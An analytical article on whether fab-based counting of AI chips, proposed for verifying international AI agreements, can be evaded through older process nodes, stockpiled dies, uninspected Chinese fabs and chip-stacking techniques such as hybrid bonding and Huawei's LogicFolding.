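# Whether AI compute can escape fab-based monitoring through older nodes and stockpiles

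## What a fab count claims to show, and the six assumptions behind it

Fab monitoring means estimating or inspecting the output of chip factories (fabs) to learn how many AI chips exist. The idea comes from research on international agreements about AI. If governments agreed to limit how large an AI system anyone may train, each would want to check that the others complied. The verifier, meaning the party doing the checking, would need to know how much computing power the others have. Many proposals start by counting chips because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, whereas software and data are easy to copy and leave little trace. The obvious place to count chips is at the few fabs that make them.

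A fab count gives the number of chips that left certain factories after a certain date. The verifier wants to know the total computing power that somebody could switch on today, and estimating that from a fab count takes several assumptions.

### How an AI chip comes about

An accelerator is a chip designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU, Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design such chips and leave the manufacturing to others. The fab prints many copies of one circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Each copy, once cut out, is a die. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm), but the names no longer match the size of any one feature of the chip. In 2026 the leading-edge nodes are the 5 nm class and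 below, and the older nodes are the 7 nm class and everything before it, including 14 nm and 28 nm.

A logic die, the part that calculates, is of little use for large AI models unless data reaches it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the memory maker builds by stacking several memory dies, supplies that data from right beside the logic die. Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory into one unit. The main packaging method is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The unit is then mounted on a board, and after final assembly the accelerator goes into a server rack.

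Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that the logic die is made about 16 weeks before shipment and packaged about 8 weeks before. A die therefore ordinarily spends about two months waiting or traveling between the two steps. A company can also hold dies back for much longer. A store of finished but unpackaged dies is called a die bank.

Very few firms can do any of this at scale. TSMC has roughly 90 per cent of the world's advanced fabrication. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90 per cent too. On a concentration index where a pure monopoly scores 10,000, advanced packaging scores 8,100 and HBM scores 4,174. The study's figure of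 92 per cent for Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic dates from 2021, and some plants in the United States have since begun production, but nobody disputes that the supply chain is highly concentrated.

To choose which of the three inputs to count, a verifier can use Epoch AI's comparison of the world's 2025 supply of each with the amount used by the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon).

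| Input | Main producers | Estimated supply for chips of 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies, 3–5 nm | TSMC, about 90% | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

Most leading-edge wafers are not used for AI accelerators, so a wafer count alone is an imprecise measure of AI chip production. An error of one per cent in the world total of leading-edge wafers equals about eight per cent of the wafers used for these four companies' accelerators. Counts at memory and packaging plants track AI production more closely, because nearly everything that passes through them is for AI. The serious proposals for "fab monitoring" therefore cover these plants as well as leading-edge fabs.

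### The unit of account

Chips differ in power, so a verifier needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of accelerator shipments, the conversion takes each chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips:

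H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations of the H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy. It leaves out memory, so Nvidia's H200 counts the same as an H100, which has the same arithmetic peak but less memory and slower memory. It also leaves out networking, so a thousand accelerators wired together in one hall count the same as a thousand in separate offices. Finally, it assumes that software gets the same fraction of peak performance out of every chip. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives a measure of how far off this assumption can be, using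 its own scale that also weighs memory bandwidth and the links between chips. AMD's MI300X scored 1.55 times an H100 on paper but only 0.89 times in measured operation, while the H200 scored 1.26 on paper and 1.14 in operation.

Counting in H100-equivalents can overstate or understate what chips can do. Epoch AI has since built a second index that includes memory and chip-to-chip communication. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The H100-equivalent is adequate for adding up a national stock, but it is a poor guide to what a particular cluster can do.

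### Who proposes to count, and why

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes the most detailed case for starting at the factory. Scher and Thiergart first consider searching for secret data centres and find that approach weak. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Distributed training could let twenty such sites, far apart, train one model together in place of a single site with 100,000 chips. By contrast, fewer than 20 fabs make advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart have in mind an adversary state that would spend billions of dollars on evasion, so they want to track each chip from its manufacture onward.

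The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, has put this into a draft treaty. Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) has a technical body monitor the fabrication of logic and HBM, then testing, packaging and assembly. The body tracks each new chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Production stops where monitoring does not work. The treaty's governing council may also cap annual output so that no country can stockpile chips and then withdraw. These measures support a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which the treaty forbids or regulates a training run. If chips leaked even from monitored production, the drafters would consider banning new AI chips altogether.

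Other researchers give the count a smaller role. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between checking what states declare and checking that they have left nothing out. Knowledge of production helps with the second task, the search for undeclared compute (AI-capable hardware that its holder has not reported). Their plan relies more on security features in chips, external sensors, whistleblowers and intelligence services. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues focus on compute because a verifier can control a physical asset more easily than data or algorithms. They deliberately assume a worst case in which training across many small sites loses almost no efficiency, which would make small data centres matter as much as large ones.

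*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. Six include some tracking of chip production, and only three include fab inspections.

### Estimating from outside and inspecting on site

Tracking and inspection produce results of different quality. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification, which a state can do without the other side's consent, from cooperative verification, in which the inspected state helps demonstrate its own compliance. Estimating fab output from public records is a unilateral method.

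Epoch AI's procedure is an example of an outside estimate. TSMC reports its revenue by process node, and nodes of 7 nm and below brought in 74 per cent of its wafer revenue in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). To estimate the number of wafers, Epoch AI divides the revenue from the relevant nodes by an estimated price per wafer, then scales the result up using TSMC's market share. For memory, it starts from Micron's public statements about the size of the HBM market, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry trackers' estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later.

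Separately, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sold, mostly by dividing revenue by average prices. It converts those sales into wafers, memory and packages, adjusts the dates for manufacturing lags, and compares the result with the supply figures. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* presents this comparison as a check on the sales figures. Agreement between the two sets of figures is decent evidence that neither is far off, though they share some sources.

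Most of the 90 per cent intervals in the sales database span a factor of about two, so an estimate of one million chips has a range of roughly 700,000 to 1.5 million. The institute is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed shipments, and least confident in its Amazon figures. More important for a treaty, the method relies on companies that owe their investors honest accounts. A state that wanted to hide chip production could have its chipmakers publish false figures or none.

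On-site inspection would let monitors observe chip production directly instead of inferring it from outside. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors and cameras inside the fabs, interviews with employees, and audits of inventory. The inspectors would check that a plant has the capacity it declares and makes nothing unauthorised. Firms along the supply chain would document every transfer and store of components. Such a count could in principle be exact and could identify each chip, which outside estimates never do. Scher and Thiergart think fab inspection could start within a year, given political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they have low confidence in most of their feasibility ratings. Nobody has set up such an inspectorate, and the public figures for the world's AI compute are outside estimates.

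### One line of bookkeeping

What a fab count contributes, with either method, fits into one identity. Every term is in H100-equivalents:

compute in use = baseline stock + monitored production + unmonitored production − retirements − chips stored unused

The baseline stock is all AI-capable chips that exist on the day monitoring begins, whether they are running in a data centre or stored in a warehouse. Production and retirements are counted from that day on. The identity holds by definition, and a fab count supplies one of its five terms.

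A fab count needs a rule for unfinished chips. Suppose a die leaves the fab before monitoring begins and is packaged a year later. The verifier's initial inventory misses it because it is not yet a finished chip, and inspectors at the fab miss it because it has already left. Unless someone also counts chips at the packaging plant, it ends up in unmonitored production, even though it came from a fab that inspectors now watch.

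The two subtractions are less of a worry for a cautious verifier, because leaving them out gives an upper bound on the compute in use. Epoch AI makes no explicit deduction for retired chips in its database. Similarly, Article V of the draft agreement counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction.

The baseline has no such shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, give or take 20 per cent, and that inspectors then count 5 million new ones without error. The total is 25 million, give or take 4 million, because an accurate count of new chips doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the baseline. The real stock is of this order or larger. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of 15 million in January 2026, and the computing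 power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

### The six premises

To estimate total AI compute from fab output, a verifier has to treat every other term in the identity as zero, small or known, which amounts to making six assumptions.

1. Capable chips need leading-edge nodes. The main accelerators of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD come from the 3 to 5 nm range, which is why so few fabs seem to matter. The premise fails if designers can get useful performance out of an older node.
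2. The verifier watches every fab that can make capable chips. It fails if a state keeps such a fab closed to inspectors, as China could with the ones that produce Huawei's accelerators.
3. Chips enter use soon after leaving the fab. It fails if someone stores dies, memory or finished accelerators and puts them to work years later.
4. The verifier knows the baseline stock. It fails if holders do not report what they have and sales records do not reveal where it went.
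5. The verifier can tell AI chips from other chips. Scher and colleagues point to a large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication units as the identifying marks, and the premise fails if chips without those marks can do AI work too.
6. Old chips soon cease to matter. It fails if owners keep them running for longer than "a few years", the typical life that Scher and colleagues assume.

If capable chips need leading-edge nodes and the verifier watches every fab that has them, the only unmonitored supply is dies stored beforehand. Much of the optimism in the literature rests on these two assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips is a solvable problem today, since covert fabs cannot yet make frontier AI chips and a treaty could halt production at any plant that inspectors cannot monitor. A verifier would then need to search for hidden hardware only once, they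 say, when the agreement starts. Their conclusion holds for the hardware they consider, which excludes consumer GPUs and ordinary processors. Scher and Thiergart are warier, writing that if people could pool gaming GPUs for a large training run, it would pose major problems for verification. Article VI's drafters mention China's emerging domestic chip supply as a caveat but still judge production monitoring quite feasible.

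A fab count assumes that chips are put to use rather than stored. If some are stockpiled, the count overstates the compute in use today. When those chips are later installed, the compute in use can jump without any new production, and a verifier who monitors only fabs gets no warning.

Old chips' share of the world's stock has shrunk quickly in recent years, mainly because new chips arrived so fast. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. An agreement that caps production would end that growth, and the chips that existed when it began would keep their share of the total for as long as they worked. The cap would therefore undermine one of the assumptions that make the agreement easy to verify.

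### Chips never counted and chips lost from view

A verifier can fail to account for a chip because of a gap in the count or a loss of custody. A gap occurs when the chip was never counted because it came from an unmonitored fab, was made before the count began and never declared, or fell outside the definition of an AI chip. A loss of custody occurs when the verifier counted the chip but later lost track of it through resale, theft or smuggling. Public estimates already include many accelerators with a recorded sale but no known owner, though it might be fairer to say that custody of these was never established than that it was lost.

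Wider inspection of fabs, memory plants and packaging lines closes a gap in new production, but tracking chips that have already left the plant requires transfer records, a register of owners and checks at data centres. Article VI is meant to connect the two by following each chip until it is installed. Article V requires each member state to ensure that every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory is in a declared facility, and to send the technical body an updated register of these clusters at least every 90 days. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to have great trouble finding a lost chip, since from any distance it looks like other computer hardware. Smuggling a chip does not change the world total, but it makes two national totals wrong, which matters for a limit that applies country by country.

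## Can a useful AI accelerator be built on an older node?

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on Nvidia V100s, which are 12 nm chips, although 7 nm chips were already on the market by then. The first premise, that capable chips need leading-edge nodes, is therefore false if it means that chips from older nodes cannot do serious AI work. It could still hold in a weaker sense if accelerators from older nodes need so much more electricity, memory, packaging or money that nobody would build enough of them to make a verifier's total significantly wrong.

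### What a newer node buys

A newer node prints smaller transistors. More of them fit on a die, they switch faster, and each switch takes less energy. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM on AI chips at 12 nm, gives these estimates, with 12 nm set to 1:

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
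| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

A 5 nm die holds about four and a half times as many transistors as a 12 nm die of the same size, and the same circuit draws less than half the power at 5 nm. Moving from 5 nm to 3 nm helps much less, because the transistors are smaller but cost almost the same and draw no less power.

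Transistor density has improved faster than energy use, so each generation of accelerator runs hotter. According to TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here*, Nvidia's power limit rose from 300 watts for the V100 to 400–500 watts for the A100 and 700 watts for the H100. Foundries claim that each new node cuts power per transistor by 20 to 30 per cent, but TechInsights objects that this leaves out the rising resistance of the wiring.

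### The same supply from three nodes

The V100 has a listed peak of 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second (TFLOPS) at 300 watts (NVIDIA, 2019). The 7 nm A100 reaches 312 TFLOPS at 400 watts, and the H100, made on a TSMC 5 nm-class process, reaches 989 TFLOPS at 700 watts. The comparison has to use 16-bit arithmetic because the older chips lack the H100's 8-bit floating-point format. Epoch AI also uses 16-bit figures in place of 8-bit ones for Huawei's Ascend 910C.

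chips needed = 100,000 × 989 ÷ peak TFLOPS of the chip

| Chip | Node | Chips needed | Power before cooling | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (32 GB) | 12 nm | 791,000 | 237 MW | 25 million GB |
| A100 (40 GB) | 7 nm | 317,000 | 127 MW | 13 million GB |
| H100 (80 GB) | 5 nm class | 100,000 | 70 MW | 8 million GB |

The V100 fleet draws 3.4 times as much power as the H100 fleet, which is a heavy but not prohibitive penalty. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 AI chips in 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and those would draw 140 MW at 700 watts each. The power needs of the leading systems have doubled every year. A government could supply the 237 MW that the V100 fleet needs, although a load of that size might help a verifier find the site.

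Wafers turn out to be a small matter. The V100's die measures about 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The usual estimate for a 300 mm wafer divides the wafer's area by the die's and subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge:

dies per wafer ≈ (π × 150² ÷ 815) − (π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 815)) ≈ 63

If every die worked, 791,000 chips would take about 12,600 wafers. TSMC planned its 16 nm plant in Nanjing for 20,000 wafers a month, so the chips would use about 19 days of the plant's capacity, or 5 per cent of its yearly output.

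Defects fall more or less at random, so the share of dies that work, called the yield, drops exponentially as dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70 per cent good dies at 137 square millimetres yields 12 per cent at 800. At 12 per cent, the V100 fleet would need about 105,000 wafers, or five months of the Nanjing plant's output. That yield is pessimistic for a process as mature as 12 nm. Nvidia also sells the V100 with a few of its processing blocks switched off, which lets it use many defective dies.

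The wafers are also cheap. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reports a modelled price of $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer in 2020. Scaling that price by the ratio in *Defying Moore* gives about $5,500 per wafer at 12 nm, so 12,600 wafers would cost around $70 million.

Memory costs more. The V100 fleet would need 25 million GB of HBM, which comes to about $380 million at $15 per gigabyte, a price Epoch AI calls very conservative. That much memory is little more than one per cent of the world's 2025 supply, so a buyer with access to the world market could get it. It would be harder for a country without that access. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators in 2026. At 96 GB each, that is 23 million GB, slightly less than the V100 fleet would need.

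The amount of packaging needed also grows with the number of chips. I assume that about 30 packages of this size fit on one packaging wafer, which would be generous for larger designs. The V100 fleet would then need about 26,000 packaging wafers, or 4 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, and the H100 fleet would need about an eighth as many.

An old-node programme hardly shows in a count of wafers, but it needs more memory and more packages per unit of computing power than a modern one. This helps a verifier slightly, because counts at memory and packaging plants would reveal the programme if its design uses HBM. Scale also matters, since a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents is under one per cent of the world's stock at the start of 2026, while ten such fleets would draw 2.4 gigawatts and take about 12 per cent of a year's HBM.

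### What can stand in for a smaller transistor

The V100 dates from 2017, and Nvidia has improved its circuits as well as its transistors since then. Comparing it with the H100 therefore exaggerates what the node contributes. *Defying Moore* tries to separate the two with a simple model. It divides a job's running time on the old chip into a share *r* that depends on memory bandwidth, a share that depends on arithmetic, and a share that depends on latency (delays that neither more bandwidth nor more arithmetic would remove). Each share then speeds up by its own factor *s*:

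speed-up = 1 ÷ (r_bandwidth ÷ s_bandwidth + r_arithmetic ÷ s_arithmetic + r_latency ÷ s_latency)

Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic up to 14.5 times as fast, since 6.7 times as many units fit on the die and each runs about 2.2 times as fast. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because a 12 nm chip can connect to the same HBM. A job that spends 64 per cent of its time on arithmetic, 26 per cent on memory and 10 per cent on latency therefore runs only 2.9 times as fast. Moving from 12 nm to 5 nm makes the same job 2.6 times as fast.

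*Defying Moore* treats a 2.9-fold gain as an upper limit for language models, which is too strong. In the article's own measurements on a real V100, the language model BERT spent 72 per cent of its time on arithmetic, 25 per cent on memory and 3 per cent on latency. Those shares give a gain of about 3.2-fold. A job with 90 per cent arithmetic and 10 per cent memory would gain about sixfold. The article is still right that a chip gets little from faster transistors if it spends much of its time waiting for memory.

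The article then presents a design for a 12 nm accelerator, Galileo, with simpler control circuits and less data movement than a GPU. The version meant to rival the H100 fills an 830 square millimetre die and reaches 590 TFLOPS at 350 watts, so 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 168,000 chips and 59 MW. The fair comparison is with the low-power H100 that the article uses, which reaches 756 TFLOPS at the same 350 watts and would need 46 MW for the same total compute.

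Nobody has built Galileo. Its performance figures come from a simulation, and its power and area figures come from estimation tools. It averaged 1.4 times the H100's performance in running models and 1.1 times in training them, but it did worse than the H100 at training BERT, the test closest to a modern language model. The H100 did better on that test because it switched to 8-bit arithmetic, which a 12 nm chip could also use. The tests covered single chips and models that are small by today's standards. A 12 nm fleet of this size would therefore draw between 59 MW, if the simulation is right, and the 237 MW that Nvidia's actual product needs.

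Lowering numerical precision is the easiest way to get more performance from an older node. Shorter numbers need fewer transistors per operation and less memory traffic. The H100's peak, for example, doubles from 989 to 1,979 TFLOPS when it goes from 16 bits to 8. Lower precision also reduces accuracy, so software has to keep rounding errors from spoiling a training run. It doesn't close the gap with newer chips, because they use lower precision too. At 4 bits, Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as many operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950.

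Adding silicon makes yield a problem. The H100's die is already about as large as a die can be, so a designer who needs more silicon on an older node has to put several dies in one package, and one bad die or joint can waste the whole package. Huawei used less silicon in the Ascend 950, replacing the 910C's two dies of about 665 square millimetres with two of about 400, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

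The remaining option is to connect more chips. Nvidia links 72 GPUs in a rack so that all can communicate at full speed at once. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 weaker chips across 16 racks, and its next system is to link 8,192. Epoch AI explains that at that size, Huawei can't give every chip full bandwidth to every other, so performance depends on where the chips are in the network and how well the software keeps heavy traffic local. The extra switches and optical modules also draw power and fail more often. A V100 fleet with the peak performance of 100,000 H100s would have nearly four times as many chips as Colossus had in 2024, and data sheets don't show how much of that performance would be lost to networking.

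### Old-node accelerators that companies have built

Google has the longest record of building AI accelerators on these older nodes. Its first TPU, a 28 nm chip in service from 2015, performed 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. It could run trained models but not train them. The second and third generations, at 16 nm, could do both, and Google trained BERT on its TPUs in 2018. The third generation peaks at about 123 TFLOPS and 450 watts, which is roughly the V100's speed at 50% more power.

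Groq, an American chip company, chose a 14 nm process for a chip that generates text very quickly. The chip has no HBM. All its memory is on the logic die, where the arithmetic units can reach it almost immediately, but it holds only about 230 megabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs more than 300 of these chips just to hold it. The design is awkward for a verifier because the chip doesn't pass through an HBM plant or a CoWoS line, and it lacks the large HBM capacity that Scher and colleagues propose as an identifying mark.

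Huawei's Ascend line is the largest example in production today. The Ascend 950 is made on a Chinese process that Epoch AI places in the 5 to 7 nm class, and it delivers about half an H100's 8-bit performance. These chips are useful despite the older node, whatever limits their number.

### Bonding logic onto memory

In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed a return to 14 nm logic dies, stacked with 18 nm DRAM (ordinary working memory) and joined to it by hybrid bonding (TrendForce, 2025). Hybrid bonding fuses the copper pads of two pieces of silicon without solder, which allows far more connections per square millimetre.

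Bonding memory to the face of the logic die does avoid a geometric limit of normal accelerators, in which data from the HBM enters across the die's edge. Doubling the die's width and height quadruples its area and arithmetic capacity but only doubles the length of its edge. With memory bonded to the face, the room for connections grows as fast as the arithmetic capacity.

According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, Wei said that such chips could match Nvidia's 4 nm GPUs, and that a computing centre built from them would use 85 per cent less energy than a conventional one and cost 57 per cent as much. He gave no measurements. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* calls the design hypothetical and finds no evidence that it exists.

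3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives the chip's claimed speed as 120 TFLOPS. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, the chip is slightly slower than a V100 and has about 12 per cent of the speed of an H100. In that case, it could rival 4 nm chips only on jobs that spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. The centre Wei described, with 10²¹ operations per second, would need more than eight million such chips.

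A working version would still undermine a fab count more than the V100 does, because it would use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM and bonding equipment instead of CoWoS. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for its storage chips. To cover this route, a verifier would also have to monitor the bonding lines.

### LogicFolding

Huawei is trying to stack one logic die on another. It cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that finer nodes rely on, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that took apart one of Huawei's 2025 phone processors, concludes that each move to a finer node without them adds cost and risk. In May 2026 Huawei presented LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two dies bonded face to face, so that some signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the chip.

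Huawei says it will match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. The target covers only density, and the transistors remain in the 5 to 7 nm class. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) described the plan as a possible challenge to the consensus that advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet machines. Epoch AI expects the result to be less power-efficient than a true 1.4 nm chip, with lower yields and higher costs.

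Huawei's Tingbo He (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, reports results from the first folded chip, a phone processor that went on sale in September 2026. Its AI block does the same 29 trillion operations per second as its predecessor's with 66 per cent less power. She explains the saving with the standard formula for the power that a working circuit draws:

P = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle, C the capacitance it has to charge, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Long wires account for most of C, so shorter wires save power. He reports that wires on the folded paths are 20 per cent shorter on typical cores and up to 70 per cent shorter on some critical paths.

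Her own figures, however, suggest that the saving came mainly from running far more circuitry at a lower clock speed and voltage. The block's clock fell by 63 per cent and its voltage from 0.85 to 0.55, which together would cut power to about 16 per cent of the old level. Power fell only to 34 per cent, so if α stayed the same, C must have more than doubled, which means that Huawei added a lot of circuitry. She also attributes more of the saving to lower voltage than to shorter wires. The teardown in Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* is consistent with this, as it shows the AI block's area up 150 per cent across the two dies.

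Huawei reports that transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre, but it divides the transistor count by the footprint of the stack, not by the total area of silicon in it. According to Tom's Hardware, total silicon rose by about 70 per cent, from one die of just over 140 square millimetres to two of just over 120. Multiplying density by footprint suggests that the number of transistors rose by only about a third. Folding therefore puts more transistors in a package but does not get more from each wafer. A verifier would see the extra silicon by counting wafers, but not by counting packages.

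The performance figures are Huawei's own, as TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* points out. The Chinese reviewers Geekerwan have since measured 68 trillion 8-bit operations per second at full speed, compared with the 70 trillion Huawei claims. They also found that the lower die holds mostly cache and input-output circuits, so Huawei has stacked less pure logic than the name implies.

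The first folded Ascend accelerator, the 990, is not due until around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Yield is one reason for the delay. In Epoch AI's example, about half of all two-die stacks work when the dies are phone-sized, but only about 1 per cent work when the dies measure 800 square millimetres. Heat is another reason, because a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts while an Ascend draws hundreds, and data centres run their chips hard. He concedes that at full speed the folded blocks produce more heat per square millimetre than the flat ones did.

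Nvidia and TSMC responded that the industry has stacked chips for a decade, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026). Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack 1.6 nm logic in 2028, two years before the Ascend 990. LogicFolding adds nothing to the count of AI compute for the rest of this decade.

### Is it too expensive to matter?

*AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, a 2020 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the classic case against old-node compute. It argues that older AI chips raise overall costs and delays at least tenfold, largely because they use so much energy, and that this makes frontier work with them virtually impossible.

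The V100 example suggests that a tenfold increase in project cost is unlikely at 12 nm. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the V100 fleet would use about $166 million of electricity a year and the H100 fleet $49 million. The $117 million difference is small compared with the price of 100,000 H100s, about $3 billion at $30,000 each. Housing, connecting and repairing eight times as many chips would cost more than the extra electricity, and could easily double or triple the cost of a project.

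Companies choose the cheapest compute available, but a government that cannot buy leading-edge chips, or has promised not to, might well pay more for old-node compute because its alternative is to have none. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese laboratories could match top American supercomputers with Nvidia's older H200 chips at a cost premium of roughly 50 per cent. It meant this as a warning, since it assumed the laboratories would find the premium worth paying. The H200 is only one generation old and comes from the 5 nm class, so the premium at 12 nm would be higher. Scarcity also makes governments more likely to pay. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, expects chip manufacturing to limit the growth of AI compute for at least a year and says that even older chips are scarce enough to matter.

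The cost objection is strongest while leading-edge chips keep improving, because each new Nvidia generation makes a 12 nm fleet a smaller fraction of what competitors have. If an agreement stopped leading-edge production, 12 nm chips made after the freeze would keep their value relative to other chips. *Defying Moore* puts the typical time from circuit description to working chip at about 18 months, which gives a verifier a rough idea of how soon after a freeze an accelerator newly designed for an older node could appear.

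### Where 28 nm and older stops

Going back from 16 nm to 28 nm makes chips much less efficient, because the 16 nm generation also introduced a transistor shape that leaks less current. TSMC advertised its improved 16 nm process as having twice the density of 28 nm and drawing 70 per cent less power at the same speed. Applying those figures to the V100 gives a rough estimate of 1.6 million chips, drawing close to 800 MW, to match 100,000 H100s. That is over eleven times the H100 fleet's power, so CSET's tenfold penalty fits 28 nm much better than 12 nm. About 25,000 wafers would still be enough at full yield, so the obstacles would be electricity, memory and the number of packages rather than wafers.

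Training large models therefore stops being practical at about 28 nm, and 40 nm and older nodes can be left out of the count. Old nodes can still be used to run small models, as Google's first TPU showed. A verifier interested in very large training runs would miss little by monitoring only 16 nm and newer nodes.

If the limit on cluster size is low, older chips are a practical way to reach it. The draft agreement's threshold for an undeclared cluster is 16 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to about 127 V100s drawing 38 kilowatts, or roughly 250 chips made at 28 nm drawing 127 kilowatts. Neither the power nor the cost would stop anyone from building either cluster, and two or three 12 nm wafers would supply the logic dies for the V100s.

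## Domestic fabs that the verifier cannot inspect

The second premise, that the verifier watches every fab able to make capable chips, already fails in China. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, produces 7 nm-class logic chips for Huawei and other designers, and no foreign inspector counts its wafers. Outsiders can still estimate a known fab's output from sales figures, teardowns and equipment purchases, as they do for SMIC today. But if China joined an agreement and kept inspectors out, its chipmakers would have more reason to stop publishing the figures behind those estimates. A secret fab would be worse, because the verifier's estimate of total chip production would leave out its output and nobody would suspect the error.

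### Finer lines from older machines

Export controls keep ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC prints its circuits with deep-ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is 193 nm. The wavelength limits how close together the lines can be. Engineers measure this by the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and is 1.35 in the best machines of this kind. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The smallest half-pitch a single exposure can print is therefore 0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm, while the finest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip has a half-pitch of around 20 nm.

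Fabs get past the resolution limit of a single exposure by multipatterning. They either print one layer in several slightly shifted exposures or coat the sides of the printed lines and use the coatings as a finer pattern. Coating twice divides the half-pitch by four. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, claims a half-pitch of 11.95 nm with quadruple patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

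SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Epoch AI compares this with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, and expects SMIC's next process to be only 20 per cent denser than N+3.

Multipatterning lowers both throughput and yield. The extra steps occupy machines for longer, so a plant of a given size finishes fewer wafers. Each new pattern also has to line up with the last one and can introduce defects. As a hypothetical example, if each of 20 extra steps spoiled 1 per cent of the dies, the fab would lose about 18 per cent of them in total.

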